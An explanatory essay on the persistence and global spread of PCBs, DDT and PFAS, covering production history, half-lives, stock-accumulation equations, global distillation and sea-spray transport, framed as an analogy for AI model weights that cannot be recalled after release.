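# Persistent Synthetic Chemicals and AI Models That Cannot Be Recalled After Release

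## What PCBs, DDT and PFAS are, and what it means to recall a product

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), the insecticide DDT, and per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals that industry began to produce in bulk between the late 1920s and the late 1940s. They worked well, but they spread beyond the places where people used them. Traces are now found in soils, oceans, wildlife and human blood, including in regions that never made or bought them. Governments have since banned or restricted most uses of PCBs and DDT and some uses of PFAS, but nobody has managed to recover what had already escaped.

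Most products that turn out to be dangerous are easier to deal with than PCBs, DDT and PFAS. When a carmaker discovers a faulty airbag, it can use factory records to find the identification numbers of the affected cars, and registration records to find their current owners. It writes to the owners, who take their cars to a garage to have the airbag replaced. Food recalls work in a similar way but are less precise. The producer knows which shops received the batch, the shops clear it from their shelves, and a public notice asks buyers to return the food or throw it away. Some car owners never answer the letter, and some buyers have already eaten the food, but in both cases somebody can list the units and find most of them, and whoever has one can hand it over.

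A litre of PCB oil in a labelled transformer meets those conditions. Once it leaks into a river, it has no batch number or owner, and it mixes with far more water and mud than anyone could collect.

### The three chemicals

A PCB molecule consists of two linked benzene rings (six-sided rings of carbon) with one to ten chlorine atoms attached. Varying the number and position of the chlorines gives 209 compounds, and manufacturers sold mixtures of them. Chemists first made PCBs in the laboratory in 1881, according to the review *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants*, and industrial production began in the United States in 1929. PCBs were attractive as insulating oils because they carry heat away and do not catch fire or oxidise. RECETOX (2025), a Czech research centre for toxic substances, writes that PCBs were once considered an industrial miracle.

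Makers of electrical equipment filled transformers and capacitors with PCBs, mainly to reduce the risk of explosion. *Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) sorts the uses by how well they contained the chemical. Closed uses such as transformers took the largest share, and partly open ones included hydraulic fluids and vacuum pumps. Roughly 21–26% went into open uses: paint, joint sealant, ink and, above all in Japan, carbonless copy paper. The American company Monsanto made more than half of the world's supply, and buyers in at least 114 countries used it. The usual figure for total production, 1.3 million tonnes, comes from *Towards a global historical emission inventory for selected PCB congeners* (Breivik, Sweetman and colleagues, 2002), which also estimates that almost 97% of all use was in the Northern Hemisphere.

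DDT (dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane) is a single compound, again with two chlorine-bearing benzene rings. Chemists make it by reacting chlorobenzene with chloral hydrate in sulfuric acid. They had known the compound since 1874, but the Swiss chemist Paul Müller and his coworkers did not discover that it kills insects until 1939. A coat of DDT on an indoor wall works against mosquitoes for months, and this persistence made it attractive for controlling malaria as well as for farming. US production peaked in 1962 at more than 80,000 tonnes, when farmers could lawfully apply DDT to 334 agricultural commodities.

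World output of DDT rose from about 2,000 tonnes in 1941 to about 150,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, then fell to about 7,000 tonnes by 2005. These figures come from *How much persistent organic pollutants have been produced and released* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the data supplement to a review of 25 persistent organic pollutants, which are carbon-based chemicals that are toxic, last a long time, build up in living things and travel far. Total DDT production was 4.5 million tonnes, more than three times the PCB figure, but this estimate is less certain. The supplement's upper bound for DDT is 2.5 times its lower bound, compared with 1.5 times for PCBs, and an older estimate gave DDT only 2 million tonnes. Some production continues for malaria control, and it averaged about 3,500 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2014.

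PFAS are a family of substances. Under the 2021 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a substance belongs to the family, with a few exceptions, if it contains at least one fully fluorinated methyl (–CF₃) or methylene (–CF₂–) carbon atom, with no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached to that carbon. The German, Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Norwegian authorities count more than 10,000 such substances and have proposed restricting all of them across the European Union, as described in *What you need to know about the updated PFAS restriction dossier* (2025). The bond between carbon and fluorine is exceptionally strong, and many fluorinated coatings repel both water and oil.

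The best-known PFAS is polytetrafluoroethylene (PTFE), later sold as Teflon. *Human Exposure Pathways to Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFASs)*, a review, reports that Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, came across it in 1938 while working on refrigerant gases. Manufacturers later used PFAS in non-stick pans, rainwear, carpets, food packaging and firefighting foam. Two PFAS appear often in the literature, PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonic acid) and PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid). The American company 3M produced chemical relatives of PFOS on a large scale until 2002, and producers of PTFE used PFOA as a processing aid.

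A single total for PFAS would mean little, since the family includes plastics, gases and soap-like surfactants. The supplement by Li and colleagues gives about 68,000 tonnes for the starting material of PFOS and its relatives between 1958 and 2015, and between 3,000 and 18,000 tonnes for PFOA and its salts between 1951 and 2015. *Global Inventory of Fluoropolymer Production Plants and Their Associated PFAS Environmental Contamination* (Miller, Kleemann and colleagues, 2026) cites an output of 389,000 tonnes in 2023 for fluoropolymers, the plastics that include PTFE. That one year's output is more than four times the other two totals combined. The five authorities estimate that companies placed between 186,000 and 340,000 tonnes of PFAS of all kinds on the European market in 2020.

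Buyers wanted these chemicals largely because they were stable. A transformer oil has to survive decades of heat, and a wall spray that decayed overnight would be useless against malaria. The molecules stay just as stable after they leave the transformer or the wall. Sunlight, oxygen and bacteria break down most organic molecules fairly quickly, but they break down PCBs and DDT slowly and the most durable PFAS hardly at all. In *POPE*, an inventory of PFAS emissions, Simon, Ramacher and colleagues (2026) identify this stability as the reason PFAS are both widely used and risky.

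PCBs, DDT and PFAS cause harm through what they do inside living things. Their stability is not poisonous in itself, but it determines how long they can do that harm and how hard they are to remove. Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* that cleaning up a highly persistent chemical takes a great deal of energy, either to break its bonds or to separate it from the water and soil that hold it.

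The table lists the main dates. The treaty in the last column is the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, which governments adopted in 2001 and which took effect in 2004.

| | Commercial production begins | First reports far from use | First major ban or phase-out | Treaty listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | 1929 | 1960s | 1973 (open uses, OECD); 1979 (US manufacture) | 2001 |
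| DDT | Early 1940s | Mid-1960s | 1973 (United States) | 2001 |
| PFAS | Late 1940s | 1968 (human blood); early 2000s (wildlife) | 2000–2002 (PFOS, by 3M) | 2009 (PFOS); 2019 (PFOA); 2022 (PFHxS, a close relative of PFOS) |

The PFAS row needs the most qualification. Chemists found organic fluorine in human blood in 1968 but only tentatively identified PFOA in 1976. The treaty dates in that row cover just a few named groups out of the thousands of substances in the family. The treaty's DDT listing still allows production and use against disease-carrying insects.

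### Withdrawal, recall and the two kinds of stock

Withdrawal and recall are different, although people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Withdrawing a product ends further supply but leaves the units already released where they are. Recalling it means retrieving, destroying or disabling those units. The bans and phase-outs in the table were withdrawals, because they stopped production, sales or new uses but did not retrieve any of the chemicals already released.

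Withdrawal is enough for many products. If a chemical breaks down within days, contamination ends soon after the last release, as Cousins and colleagues note, and nobody has to look for it. Whether anyone can recall the released units matters only when they last and keep doing harm.

Whether a released chemical can be recalled depends largely on where it is. Stock in use is released material that is still in known or findable equipment, stores or products. Dispersed stock has passed into air, water, soil or living things. The European proposal makes much the same distinction between "technical and environmental stocks".

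Georgia is a clear example of stock in use. The country never made PCBs but imported many transformers that contained them. RECETOX reports that inspectors there tested 5,000 transformers and found PCB contamination in 288. Georgia estimates from that sample that it has nearly 1,000 contaminated transformers, holding about 327 tonnes of oil. The inspectors had to identify contaminated transformers by chemical testing, whereas a carmaker can identify recalled cars by looking up their identification numbers. But testing similarly produces a list of machines that a crew can visit and drain.

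The three chemicals differ a good deal in how much of each ever sat in such places. *What do we know about the production and release of persistent organic pollutants* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the review that the supplement belongs to, reports that about 29% of all PCBs had reached the environment by 2020, or 386,000 tonnes out of 1.326 million. For PFOA the share was 63%. For DDT it was 100%, because the review assumes that all pesticide produced was released and treats unsold stockpiles as minor. That assumption is reasonable for a pesticide, which is used by spraying it. A supplier could have recalled drums of DDT from a warehouse, but only before the DDT was sprayed.

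Some of the other 71% of PCBs burned or broke down during use and disposal, and some lies in waste dumps, so not all of it is still in transformers. Li and colleagues expect another 25,000 tonnes to escape by 2100 if countries manage the remaining equipment and waste as they do now. All these release figures are rough. Where the review could give a range, the upper bound is generally up to ten times the lower.

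The two stocks are also hard to tell apart in some cases. *Import, use, and emissions of PCBs in Switzerland from 1930 to 2100* uses a model to estimate around 300 tonnes of PCBs in Swiss landfills, and about 42 tonnes in Swiss soils at their peak in 2000. Landfills are in known places and could in principle be dug up, whereas PCBs in soil are generally not confined to identifiable sites. Old sealant in the walls of a school can also be found, but only if someone looks for it, and Melymuk and colleagues report that national inventories typically omit such open uses. Germany, one of the few countries to have made an estimate, still had about 12,000 tonnes of PCBs in open uses in 2013, and these were releasing 7 to 12 tonnes a year.

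Even when a chemical's remaining stock can be found, there may be much more contaminated material to collect than the amount of chemical produced. Users diluted PCBs to make working fluids, and careless handling later spread them into clean oil and equipment. Melymuk and colleagues explain that this turned the original 1.3 million tonnes into 17 million tonnes of contaminated material and waste, about thirteen times the mass.

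Material moves from stock in use to dispersed stock on its own, through leaks, wear, fires and careless disposal. Moving it back takes deliberate work and energy, where it is possible at all. Each year of delay therefore leaves less of a persistent chemical to recall.

### Model weights, hosted models and open-weight models

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and a much smaller program that uses them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output, and the weights determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

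The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send questions through a service and get answers back, but never receive the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Copying the weight file costs very little and leaves the original intact, and the copy works as well as the original.

Fears about losing control of AI often centre on agency, the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of a goal and to change them when an obstacle appears. PCBs, DDT and PFAS have no agency and do not copy themselves, yet people lost control of them. The question for what follows is whether something that wants nothing can permanently escape human control and, if it can, what that implies for AI models whose weights people have already copied. PCBs and DDT do eventually break down, so whether their escape counts as permanent depends largely on how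 slowly that happens.

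## Persistence: why a long half-life turns a steady release into a growing stock

Persistence is a substance's resistance to breakdown in the environment. Chemists usually state it as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the substance to break down. Cousins and colleagues give the example of a chemical with a half-life of five years, 25% of which remains after ten years. Many half-lives for PCBs and DDT in soil are also roughly five years. Nobody has been able to measure a half-life for the most durable PFAS.

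### Why the bonds hold

In air, most organic molecules break down when they react with hydroxyl radicals, which are short-lived, highly reactive fragments of water. In water and soil, microbes cause most of the breakdown, according to *Modeling lifetime and degradability of organic compounds* (2001). Sunlight splits some molecules directly, and water splits others in a reaction called hydrolysis.

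The chlorine atoms of a PCB are bonded directly to its benzene rings. Each chlorine shares some of its electrons with the ring, which strengthens the bond, and the ring blocks the side from which a water molecule would have to attack. Sinkkonen and Paasivirta (2000), in *Degradation half-life times of PCDDs, PCDFs and PCBs for environmental fate modeling*, left hydrolysis out of their estimates because it was negligibly slow.

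Sunlight breaks down PCBs more effectively, but only where it reaches them. In shallow water in summer, it halves the amount of PCBs with one to four chlorines in 17 to 210 days, according to GreenFacts' summary of a World Health Organization assessment. PCBs with seven or more chlorines absorb more light and break down more easily. In dark soil and sediment, where breakdown depends on microbes, extra chlorine slows it. *Import, use, and emissions of PCBs in Switzerland from 1930 to 2100* uses breakdown rates that fall as the number of chlorines rises.

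The carbon-fluorine bond is stronger still. Breaking it takes about 405 to 551 kilojoules per mole, according to *Enhanced degradation and defluorination of perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS) in tap water*. Fluorine atoms are small and attract electrons strongly, and in a fully fluorinated chain they shield the carbon atoms from attack. These properties explain why PFAS survive heat, light and oxidation, but may not explain why microbes fail to break them down.

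Wackett (2024), in *Evolutionary obstacles and not C–F bond strength make PFAS persistent*, argues that enzymes can break the carbon–fluorine bond, but that microbes have been under little selective pressure to evolve the other traits needed to degrade PFAS. Three bacterial enzymes remove fluorine from difluoroacetate about as fast as from fluoroacetate, although the bonds in difluoroacetate are stronger. But a microbe would gain little energy from PFOA, a common PFAS, because its carbon is already highly oxidised, and the microbe would need several new enzymes at once. Each PFOA molecule it broke down would also release up to 15 fluoride ions, which are toxic to cells.

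PCBs were easier for bacteria to break down than polyfluorinated compounds. In 1988 researchers found that bacteria in oxygen-free sediments were using PCBs, once thought non-biodegradable, in their energy metabolism. Thousands of chlorinated compounds occur naturally and some resemble PCBs, so bacteria already had suitable enzymes, whereas chemists know of no natural polyfluorinated compounds.

Wackett's article is an opinion piece, and no known organism has the full pathway it sketches for PFOA. Its argument still matters for persistence because microbes can gain the ability to break down a chemical, even though the strength of the chemical's bonds is fixed. The herbicide atrazine once lasted long enough in soil to injure the next year's crops. Several decades after its introduction, bacteria on six continents carried nearly identical genes for breaking it down, and its half-life had dropped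 to several days in some soils. However, atrazine gave those bacteria nitrogen, which is scarce in many soils, and PFOA contains no nitrogen.

### What DDT and PFAS turn into

A short half-life is reassuring only if the breakdown products are harmless or short-lived themselves. DDT has a weak point where three chlorines are attached to a carbon outside the rings. When it loses one of these chlorines and a neighbouring hydrogen, it becomes DDE. The four remaining chlorines are attached to ring carbons or to a double-bonded carbon, both of which hold chlorine more firmly.

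*DDT, DDE, and DDD*, a profile by the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, describes several ways DDT turns into DDE. Alkaline water at pH 9 converts half of the DDT in 81 days, and sunlight and soil microbes also produce DDE. In flooded soil, which has little oxygen, more of the DDT becomes a related compound, DDD. Microbes often fail to break down DDE, with or without oxygen. When researchers returned in 1994 to a contaminated field they had used for an experiment in 1971, DDE was the main residue.

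Schenker, Scheringer and Hungerbühler (2007), in *Including Degradation Products of Persistent Organic Pollutants*, modelled a single release of DDT at the equator. The amount of DDT in the soil began to fall at once, while its breakdown products, DDE and DDD, built up for three to four years. After about ten years there was more of each than of DDT. Including the breakdown products increased the overall persistence of DDT by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 58 for another insecticide, heptachlor. The factor for DDT is probably too low, because the model used a half-life in air of 1.4 days for DDE, from a single computer estimate, and 15 days for DDT, for which measurements existed.

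Many PFAS start to break down easily but then stop. Their molecules have a fluorinated part and an ordinary part that contains hydrogen, which microbes can feed on. The microbes typically leave behind a perfluoroalkyl acid, such as PFOA, in which fluorine has replaced every hydrogen on the carbon chain. Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues (2020), in *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management*, conclude that the vast majority of PFAS either do not degrade or degrade into stable substances that are still PFAS.

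The smallest of these acids, trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), has many sources, including refrigerant gases, pesticides and medicines. Some refrigerants, such as HFO-1234yf, can turn completely into TFA. In *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)*, Arp, Gredelj and colleagues (2024) identify only two natural processes that might destroy TFA and judge that the loss is probably negligible. Concentrations in a set of Californian streams rose sixfold between 1998 and about 2021. Emissions were also rising, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from accumulation.

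### Measured half-lives and how far to trust them

| Substance | Conditions | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Range across the family | About 8 months to 6 years |
| DDT with its products | Tropical and subtropical soils | 22 to 365 days; over 672 days in one very acidic soil |
| DDT | Temperate soils | 837 to 6,087 days (2.3 to 17 years) |
| DDT residues | Forest soils in Maine | 20 to 30 years |
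| DDE | Most tropical soils tested | 151 to 271 days |
| DDE | Temperate soils | More than 20 years |
| PFOA and similar acids | Soil and water | Too long to observe; possibly decades, centuries or more |
| TFA | Environment generally | Uncertain; possibly centuries or millennia |

The PCB range is an older estimate quoted in *A chronicle of the changes undergone by a maritime territory*. The DDT and DDE figures are from ATSDR, and the estimate for PFOA and its relatives is from Cousins and colleagues. The TFA estimate is from *Changes in tropospheric air quality related to the protection of stratospheric ozone*, which does not treat this persistence as a major concern because TFA has low toxicity and animals excrete it easily. Arp and colleagues disagree, citing signs of reproductive and liver toxicity in mammals.

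Some of these numbers overstate how fast the chemicals break down. The tropical figures for DDT measure how fast it disappeared from the soil, but much of it evaporated without breaking down and could settle elsewhere.

These chemicals also disappear more slowly as time passes. DDT moves into tiny pores in soil particles, where microbes cannot reach it, so the second half takes considerably longer to disappear than the first. Atrazine shows the same effect. *To be or not to be degraded* (Schäffer, Fenner and colleagues, 2022) notes that its half-life is weeks to months, yet low concentrations remain in European soil and water some thirty years after the European Union banned it.

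Schäffer and colleagues also argue that much of the spread in published half-lives is real. Temperature, acidity, light, nutrients and the local microbes all change how fast the same chemical breaks down, so better tests would not reduce the range to one number. They find that tests reliably identify chemicals at the extremes, including PFOA, and that the disputes concern those in the middle.

Weak data add to the uncertainty. Sinkkonen and Paasivirta had no soil measurements for dioxins, which are chlorinated relatives of PCBs, so they derived soil half-lives from Baltic Sea sediment. *New Data Set of Polychlorinated Dibenzo-p-dioxin and Dibenzofuran Half-Lives* reports direct measurements in soil, which show that the values modellers generally use can be off by up to a factor of ten. Half-lives in the human body are a separate quantity and vary even more. Idowu et al. (2023) found that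 published values for the same PCB in blood differ by nearly four orders of magnitude.

### From half-life to stock

A half-life describes what happens to a single release. Factories and farms release chemicals year after year, and for that case the useful quantity is the stock, the total amount in the environment at a given time. If S is the stock, E the emissions per year and k the fraction that breaks down per unit of time, then

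dS/dt = E − kS, where k = ln 2 / half-life

Because a fixed fraction of the stock is lost in each period, losses grow with the stock. The stock therefore rises until losses equal emissions, and it levels off at E / k. Here E is the emission rate and k is the loss rate constant, which equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the half-life.

Suppose people release 100 tonnes of a chemical a year. If its half-life is 2 days, the stock levels off at about 0.8 tonnes. If its half-life is 2,000 days, or roughly five and a half years, the same emissions produce a stock that levels off at about 790 tonnes, a thousand times as much.

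The long-lived chemical also takes a thousand times longer to reach its final level. Starting from zero, the stock after time t is (E / k)(1 − e^(−kt)), which reaches half of its final level after one half-life and 99.9% after about ten. Ten half-lives is 20 days for the short-lived chemical and about 55 years for the long-lived one. During those 55 years, the contamination gets worse every year even though emissions stay constant. After ten years, about 570 of the 1,000 tonnes released would remain.

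With a half-life of a century, the stock would level off at about 14,400 tonnes after roughly a thousand years. After 50 years, 4,200 of the 5,000 tonnes released would remain. Perfluoroalkyl acids may last even longer, and their stock is close to the total amount ever released or formed from other PFAS.

The equation assumes that k stays constant. In soils where DDT breaks down more slowly as it ages, the real stock lasts longer than the equation predicts.

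### A model world with four chemicals

Chemicals also move between air, water and soil, which a model with a single stock leaves out. Cousins and colleagues therefore built a simple model of the whole Earth with three compartments: the lowest 6,000 metres of the atmosphere, the top 100 metres of the ocean and the top 10 centimetres of soil. A chemical can break down in any compartment, move to another, or leave the model for the stratosphere, the deep ocean or deeper soil.

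The model simulates four hypothetical chemicals, each released to air at a constant 100 moles per hour. The chemicals differ in half-life and in how readily they dissolve in octanol rather than water. Octanol is an oily alcohol that stands in for fat and organic matter.

| Chemical | Half-life | Preference for octanol over water | Amount at steady state | Time to steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
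| A | 2 days | 100 to 1 | 6,920 moles | 20 days |
| B | 2,000 days | 100 to 1 | 4.14 million moles | 33 years |
| C | 2 days | 100 million to 1 | 6,940 moles | 20 days |
| D | 2,000 days | 100 million to 1 | 3.69 million moles | 48.5 years |

Steady state here means 99.9% of the final amount. (One figure caption in the paper gives about 33 years for chemical D, but the table of results has 48.5.)

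For A and C, the single-stock equation gives almost exactly the model's amounts. For B and D it gives 6.9 million moles, well above the model's figures, because 40% to 47% of what people release eventually drifts or sinks out of the three compartments. Cousins and colleagues point out that these are not true losses, because the chemical still exists in places the model does not cover.

The preference for octanol barely affects the total, but it largely determines where the chemical ends up. D's half-life is 1,000 times as long as C's. At steady state, soil holds 119,000 times as much D as C, but the concentration of D in air is only 136 times that of C. Nearly all of C breaks down in the air before it can settle, while D lasts long enough to reach the ground and stays there.

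In a second run, emissions of C and D rose steadily for ten years and then fell to zero over the next ten. The concentration of C rose and fell with emissions. The concentration of D kept rising after emissions began to fall, peaked in year 14.5, and then declined slowly for many years after emissions ended. According to the single-stock equation, breakdown removes only about 43% as much D as people add in year 10, when emissions peak, so the stock keeps growing until rising losses match falling emissions. *Correction* (Cousins, Ng and colleagues, 2019) later replaced some wrong concentration values on the vertical axis of the graph for D, but did not change the timing of the peak.

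The four chemicals are simpler than real ones because each has the same half-life in air, water and soil. That is a fair approximation for perfluoroalkyl acids, which last a long time everywhere, but a poor one for DDT, which has an estimated half-life of 37 hours as a vapour and lasts for years in temperate soil. The long tail also appears in field data. *Spatial and Temporal Analysis, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of PCB Water Concentrations* found roughly constant PCB levels in US waters from 1997 to 2020, decades after US manufacture ended, although heavily sampled polluted rivers probably influence that result.

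### Heavy use of a short-lived chemical

Water can also contain a high concentration of a short-lived chemical if people release enough of it. People would have to release 100,000 tonnes a year of a chemical with a 2-day half-life to keep 790 tonnes of it in the environment. Some writers call such chemicals "pseudo-persistent" because they are always present. Cousins and colleagues reject the term because the chemicals are always present only because people keep releasing them.

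While the release continues, a short-lived chemical can do as much damage as a persistent one at the same concentration. The two differ once the release stops. After 20 days, 99.9% of a chemical with a two-day half-life is gone, whereas half of a chemical with a 2,000-day half-life remains after five and a half years. Stopping the release of a short-lived chemical is still not enough if the chemical breaks down into a persistent one, as HFO-1234yf does.

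### How far "forever" is true

People can destroy PFAS with enough energy or the right reagents, so the popular name "forever chemicals" is not literally true. But these methods need conditions that rivers and soils don't provide. High-temperature incineration breaks the carbon-fluorine bond, and *Enhanced degradation and defluorination* describes breaking down PFOS in tap water with cold plasma, an electrically charged gas. Wackett cites an experiment in which chemists stripped all the fluorine from PFOA at temperatures as low as 40°C, using a mild base in a special solvent.

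A chemical's persistence depends on its surroundings as well as on the molecule. For example, ATSDR gives DDE a half-life of about one day in sunlit surface water in a US summer and more than 20 years in temperate soil.

"Forever" is a reasonable description of the perfluoroalkyl acids in today's environment, because nobody has observed them breaking down at a meaningful rate in water or soil. It fits the PFAS family as a whole less well, since many other PFAS turn into these acids. It could also become less accurate if microbes evolve ways to break the acids down, as they did for atrazine, though they would gain far less from breaking down PFOA. PCBs and DDE do break down, so they are not forever chemicals, but with a half-life of 20 years, an eighth of the DDE in a field would still be there after 60 years.

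## How the chemicals spread across the planet with nothing steering them

People first spread PCBs, DDT and PFAS by selling and using them, for example by exporting PCBs and spraying DDT on fields and walls. Someone could have decided against each of those shipments and applications. Afterwards the molecules evaporated, dissolved or stuck to dust, and wind and water carried them to places nobody had chosen, with no way for anyone to redirect them.

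A sample of soil or blood doesn't directly show which kind of spread contaminated it. In the late 1980s researchers found surprisingly high levels of contaminants in Inuit people. In *The unlikely fate of a term paper*, Wania (2021) recalls that the Inuit diet of marine mammals soon explained how people took in the contaminants, but not how the contaminants had reached the Arctic Ocean. They could have travelled from the south or leaked from local sources, such as the military radar stations of the Distant Early Warning line. Determining which requires some understanding of how these molecules move.

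### Air, water and fat

A chemical that can move between two materials eventually settles into a fixed ratio of concentrations, called a partition coefficient. Three of them describe most of a chemical's movements:

- K_AW is the concentration in air divided by the concentration in water.
- K_OW is the concentration in octanol divided by the concentration in water.
- K_OA is the concentration in octanol divided by the concentration in air, and roughly equals K_OW / K_AW.

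Octanol again stands in for fat and organic matter because it has a long carbon chain like those in natural fats, as *Molecular Dynamics Simulation of the Aggregation Behavior of Typical Aromatic Pollutants* explains. A chemical with a high K_OW moves from water into fat and mud. One with a low K_OA evaporates readily, and one with a low K_AW and a low K_OW stays dissolved and moves with the water.

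Temperature changes these ratios, and a rough calculation shows how much. Take one square metre of ground with 6,000 metres of air above it, which is 6 million litres. The top 10 centimetres of soil come to 100 litres, of which perhaps 2 litres are organic matter that behaves like octanol. If the chemical moves freely between soil and air, the share in the air is

6,000,000 / (6,000,000 + 2 × K_OA)

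For a typical PCB, cooling from 25°C to −10°C raises K_OA about 70-fold.

| K_OA at 25°C | Share in air at 25°C | Share in air at −10°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 97% | 29% |
| 10 million | 23% | 0.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.3% | 0.004% |

The lightest PCBs are close to the middle row, while DDT and many of the heavier PCBs are close to the bottom row or beyond it. Even 0.3% is enough for a long-lived chemical to travel, because wind carries the vapour away and more evaporates from the soil to replace it.

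Figures in *Polychlorinated Diphenyl Ethers in the Environment* imply that the vapour pressure of a very light PCB is about 12,600 times that of a very heavy one. The light one travels as a gas, while the heavy one is close to the point at which nearly all of a substance sticks to airborne particles, and it travels as far as those particles do. Cousins and colleagues (2019) stress that heavy PCBs reach remote places despite their low volatility because they last long enough to get there.

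### Global distillation

DDT evaporates from a warm field, and the wind carries the vapour until it meets colder air. There K_OA is higher, so more of the DDT settles on soil, snow, plants and floating particles. Some of it evaporates again the next summer and moves on. It can make many such hops, so some writers call this the grasshopper effect. The more volatile compounds in a mixture hop more often and settle in colder places, so the mixture separates along the way, as alcohol and water do in a still.

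Frank Wania and his supervisor Don Mackay published this account of global distillation in the journal *Ambio* in 1993. Others had already suggested that pollutants might condense in polar cold, but nobody had developed the idea in much detail. Wania and Mackay compared published measurements of volatile compounds, such as hexachlorobenzene, with those of less volatile ones, such as PCBs and DDT. The two groups had different geographical patterns, which they related to the temperatures at which each compound moves from vapour onto particles and the ground.

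Mountains are useful for testing how temperature affects where these chemicals accumulate, because temperature there changes over short distances. *Selective trapping of organochlorine compounds in mountain lakes of temperate areas* (2001) reports on fish and sediment from 19 high lakes in Europe. The less volatile compounds had accumulated in the higher lakes. Their distribution followed average air temperature and was little affected by local sources. The energy change calculated from the sediments closely matched the theoretical value for evaporating and dissolving these compounds.

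Later work has somewhat reduced the role attributed to temperature. Chemicals also break down more slowly in the cold, so concentrations can rise towards the poles even if no extra chemical arrives there. Wania also accepts that a mixture can separate without temperature differences if its components stay in the air for different lengths of time. He now prefers "cold-trapping" to "condensation" because these vapours are always far too dilute to condense as dew does.

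Wania also notes that only some chemicals can travel as far as the poles, and only a small fraction of what circulates will ever arrive there. In *Quantifying the Global Fractionation of Polychlorinated Biphenyls*, Wania and Su (2004) used a global model that reproduced the observed rise in the share of lighter PCBs towards the north, even though it moved only minor fractions of the world's PCBs northward. Soil holds much of the rest and greatly slows its recirculation, as reported in *The global re-cycling of persistent organic pollutants is strongly retarded by soils*.

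Researchers also disagree about whether the chemicals can leave cold regions again. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Pesticides found in penguin colonies* calls global distillation a one-way process. According to Wania, the 1993 paper explicitly said that the Arctic need not be a permanent trap. The partition calculation supports that view, because warming a cold surface lowers K_OA and sends some of the chemical back into the air.

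### PFAS by river, current and sea spray

PFOA, PFOS and the other perfluoroalkyl acids carry an electric charge in water, so they hardly evaporate. Rivers take them to the oceans, which are now their largest reservoir.

*Horizontal and Vertical Distribution of Perfluoroalkyl Acids (PFAAs) in the Water Column* (Savvidou, Sha and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of these acids at 28 places in the Atlantic, from about 50°N to 50°S and as deep as 5,000 metres. The median total concentration in surface water was 105 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per litre in the north and 28 in the south. Savvidou and colleagues expected more in the north because the chemicals were mostly made and used industrially in the United States, Europe, Japan and China. An earlier cruise had found more in the south, so the pattern depends partly on where ships take samples.

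Concentrations generally fell with depth and with distance from the coast. But samples from 500 to 1,500 metres down showed a plume of contaminated water flowing out of the Mediterranean, which surface measurements had not detected. Acids with ten or more carbon atoms were also more concentrated at depth, probably because they stick to sinking particles.

Savvidou and colleagues found PFOS at two stations in the South Atlantic, near the mouth of the Rio de la Plata. One possible source is Sulfluramid, a pesticide that breaks down into PFOS and that farmers use in Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. If that is the source, trade brought the chemical to South America, and a river and the sea carried it the rest of the way.

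PFOA and PFOS escape from the ocean into the air, though scientists long assumed that these acids would stay in the water and become ever more dilute. Both are surfactants, which gather where water meets air. They collect on the surfaces of bubbles rising through seawater, and the bursting bubbles throw them into the air in fine salty droplets.

Sha, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Sea Spray Aerosol (SSA) as a Source of Perfluoroalkyl Acids (PFAAs)*, looked for this effect in air samples collected at two places on the Norwegian coast between 2018 and 2020. Levels of the acids rose and fell with sodium from sea salt, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.8. A correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variation, so other sources matter too.

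Sha, Johansson and colleagues (2024) then measured the spray directly in *Constraining global transport of perfluoroalkyl acids on sea spray aerosol*. On a research ship sailing from Southampton to the southern tip of Chile, they pumped seawater into a chamber that imitated breaking waves and sorted the droplets by size. Relative to salt, some of the acids were more than 100,000 times as concentrated in the spray as in the seawater.

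Combining these results with a model of global sea spray, they estimated how much returns to the air each year:

| | From the ocean in sea spray | From other known sources |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 49 tonnes (29–91) | 14–74 tonnes |
| PFOS | 26 tonnes (15–37) | Less than about 4 tonnes |

Between 15% and 30% of this spray-borne PFOA and PFOS falls on land, mostly along coasts, and the rest falls back into the sea. The totals are uncertain because seawater measurements existed for only 26 of the 54 ocean regions in the calculation. The model may also overestimate the effect at the two Norwegian sites. For PFOS, though, the ocean exceeds the other sources by so much that it would still exceed them even if the estimate were far off. Most PFOS now entering the air probably comes from past releases, which factories can no longer stop.

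### Rain and drinking-water guidelines

Rain brings these acids down even where nobody lives. Cousins, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary*, collected studies that had sampled rain or snow since 2010 and compared the levels of four of the acids with the strictest drinking-water guidelines they found. The lowest figure for PFOA, a median of 55 picograms per litre on the Tibetan Plateau, was about 14 times the advisory level of 4 picograms per litre that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in June 2022. PFOS often exceeded its US advisory level of 20 picograms per litre, but not in the samples from Tibet and Antarctica.

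These comparisons depend heavily on which guideline is used. The EPA's previous advisory was 70,000 picograms per litre for PFOA and PFOS combined, and the Tibetan rain contained roughly a thousandth of that. In 2024 the agency set binding limits of 4,000 picograms per litre for each. The 2022 figure for PFOA was lower than even research laboratories could normally detect in drinking water. Cousins and colleagues say they chose the strictest values and did not judge which guideline has the best evidence. Their data are strong evidence that these acids fall in rain almost everywhere, but much weaker evidence that rain everywhere is unsafe to drink.

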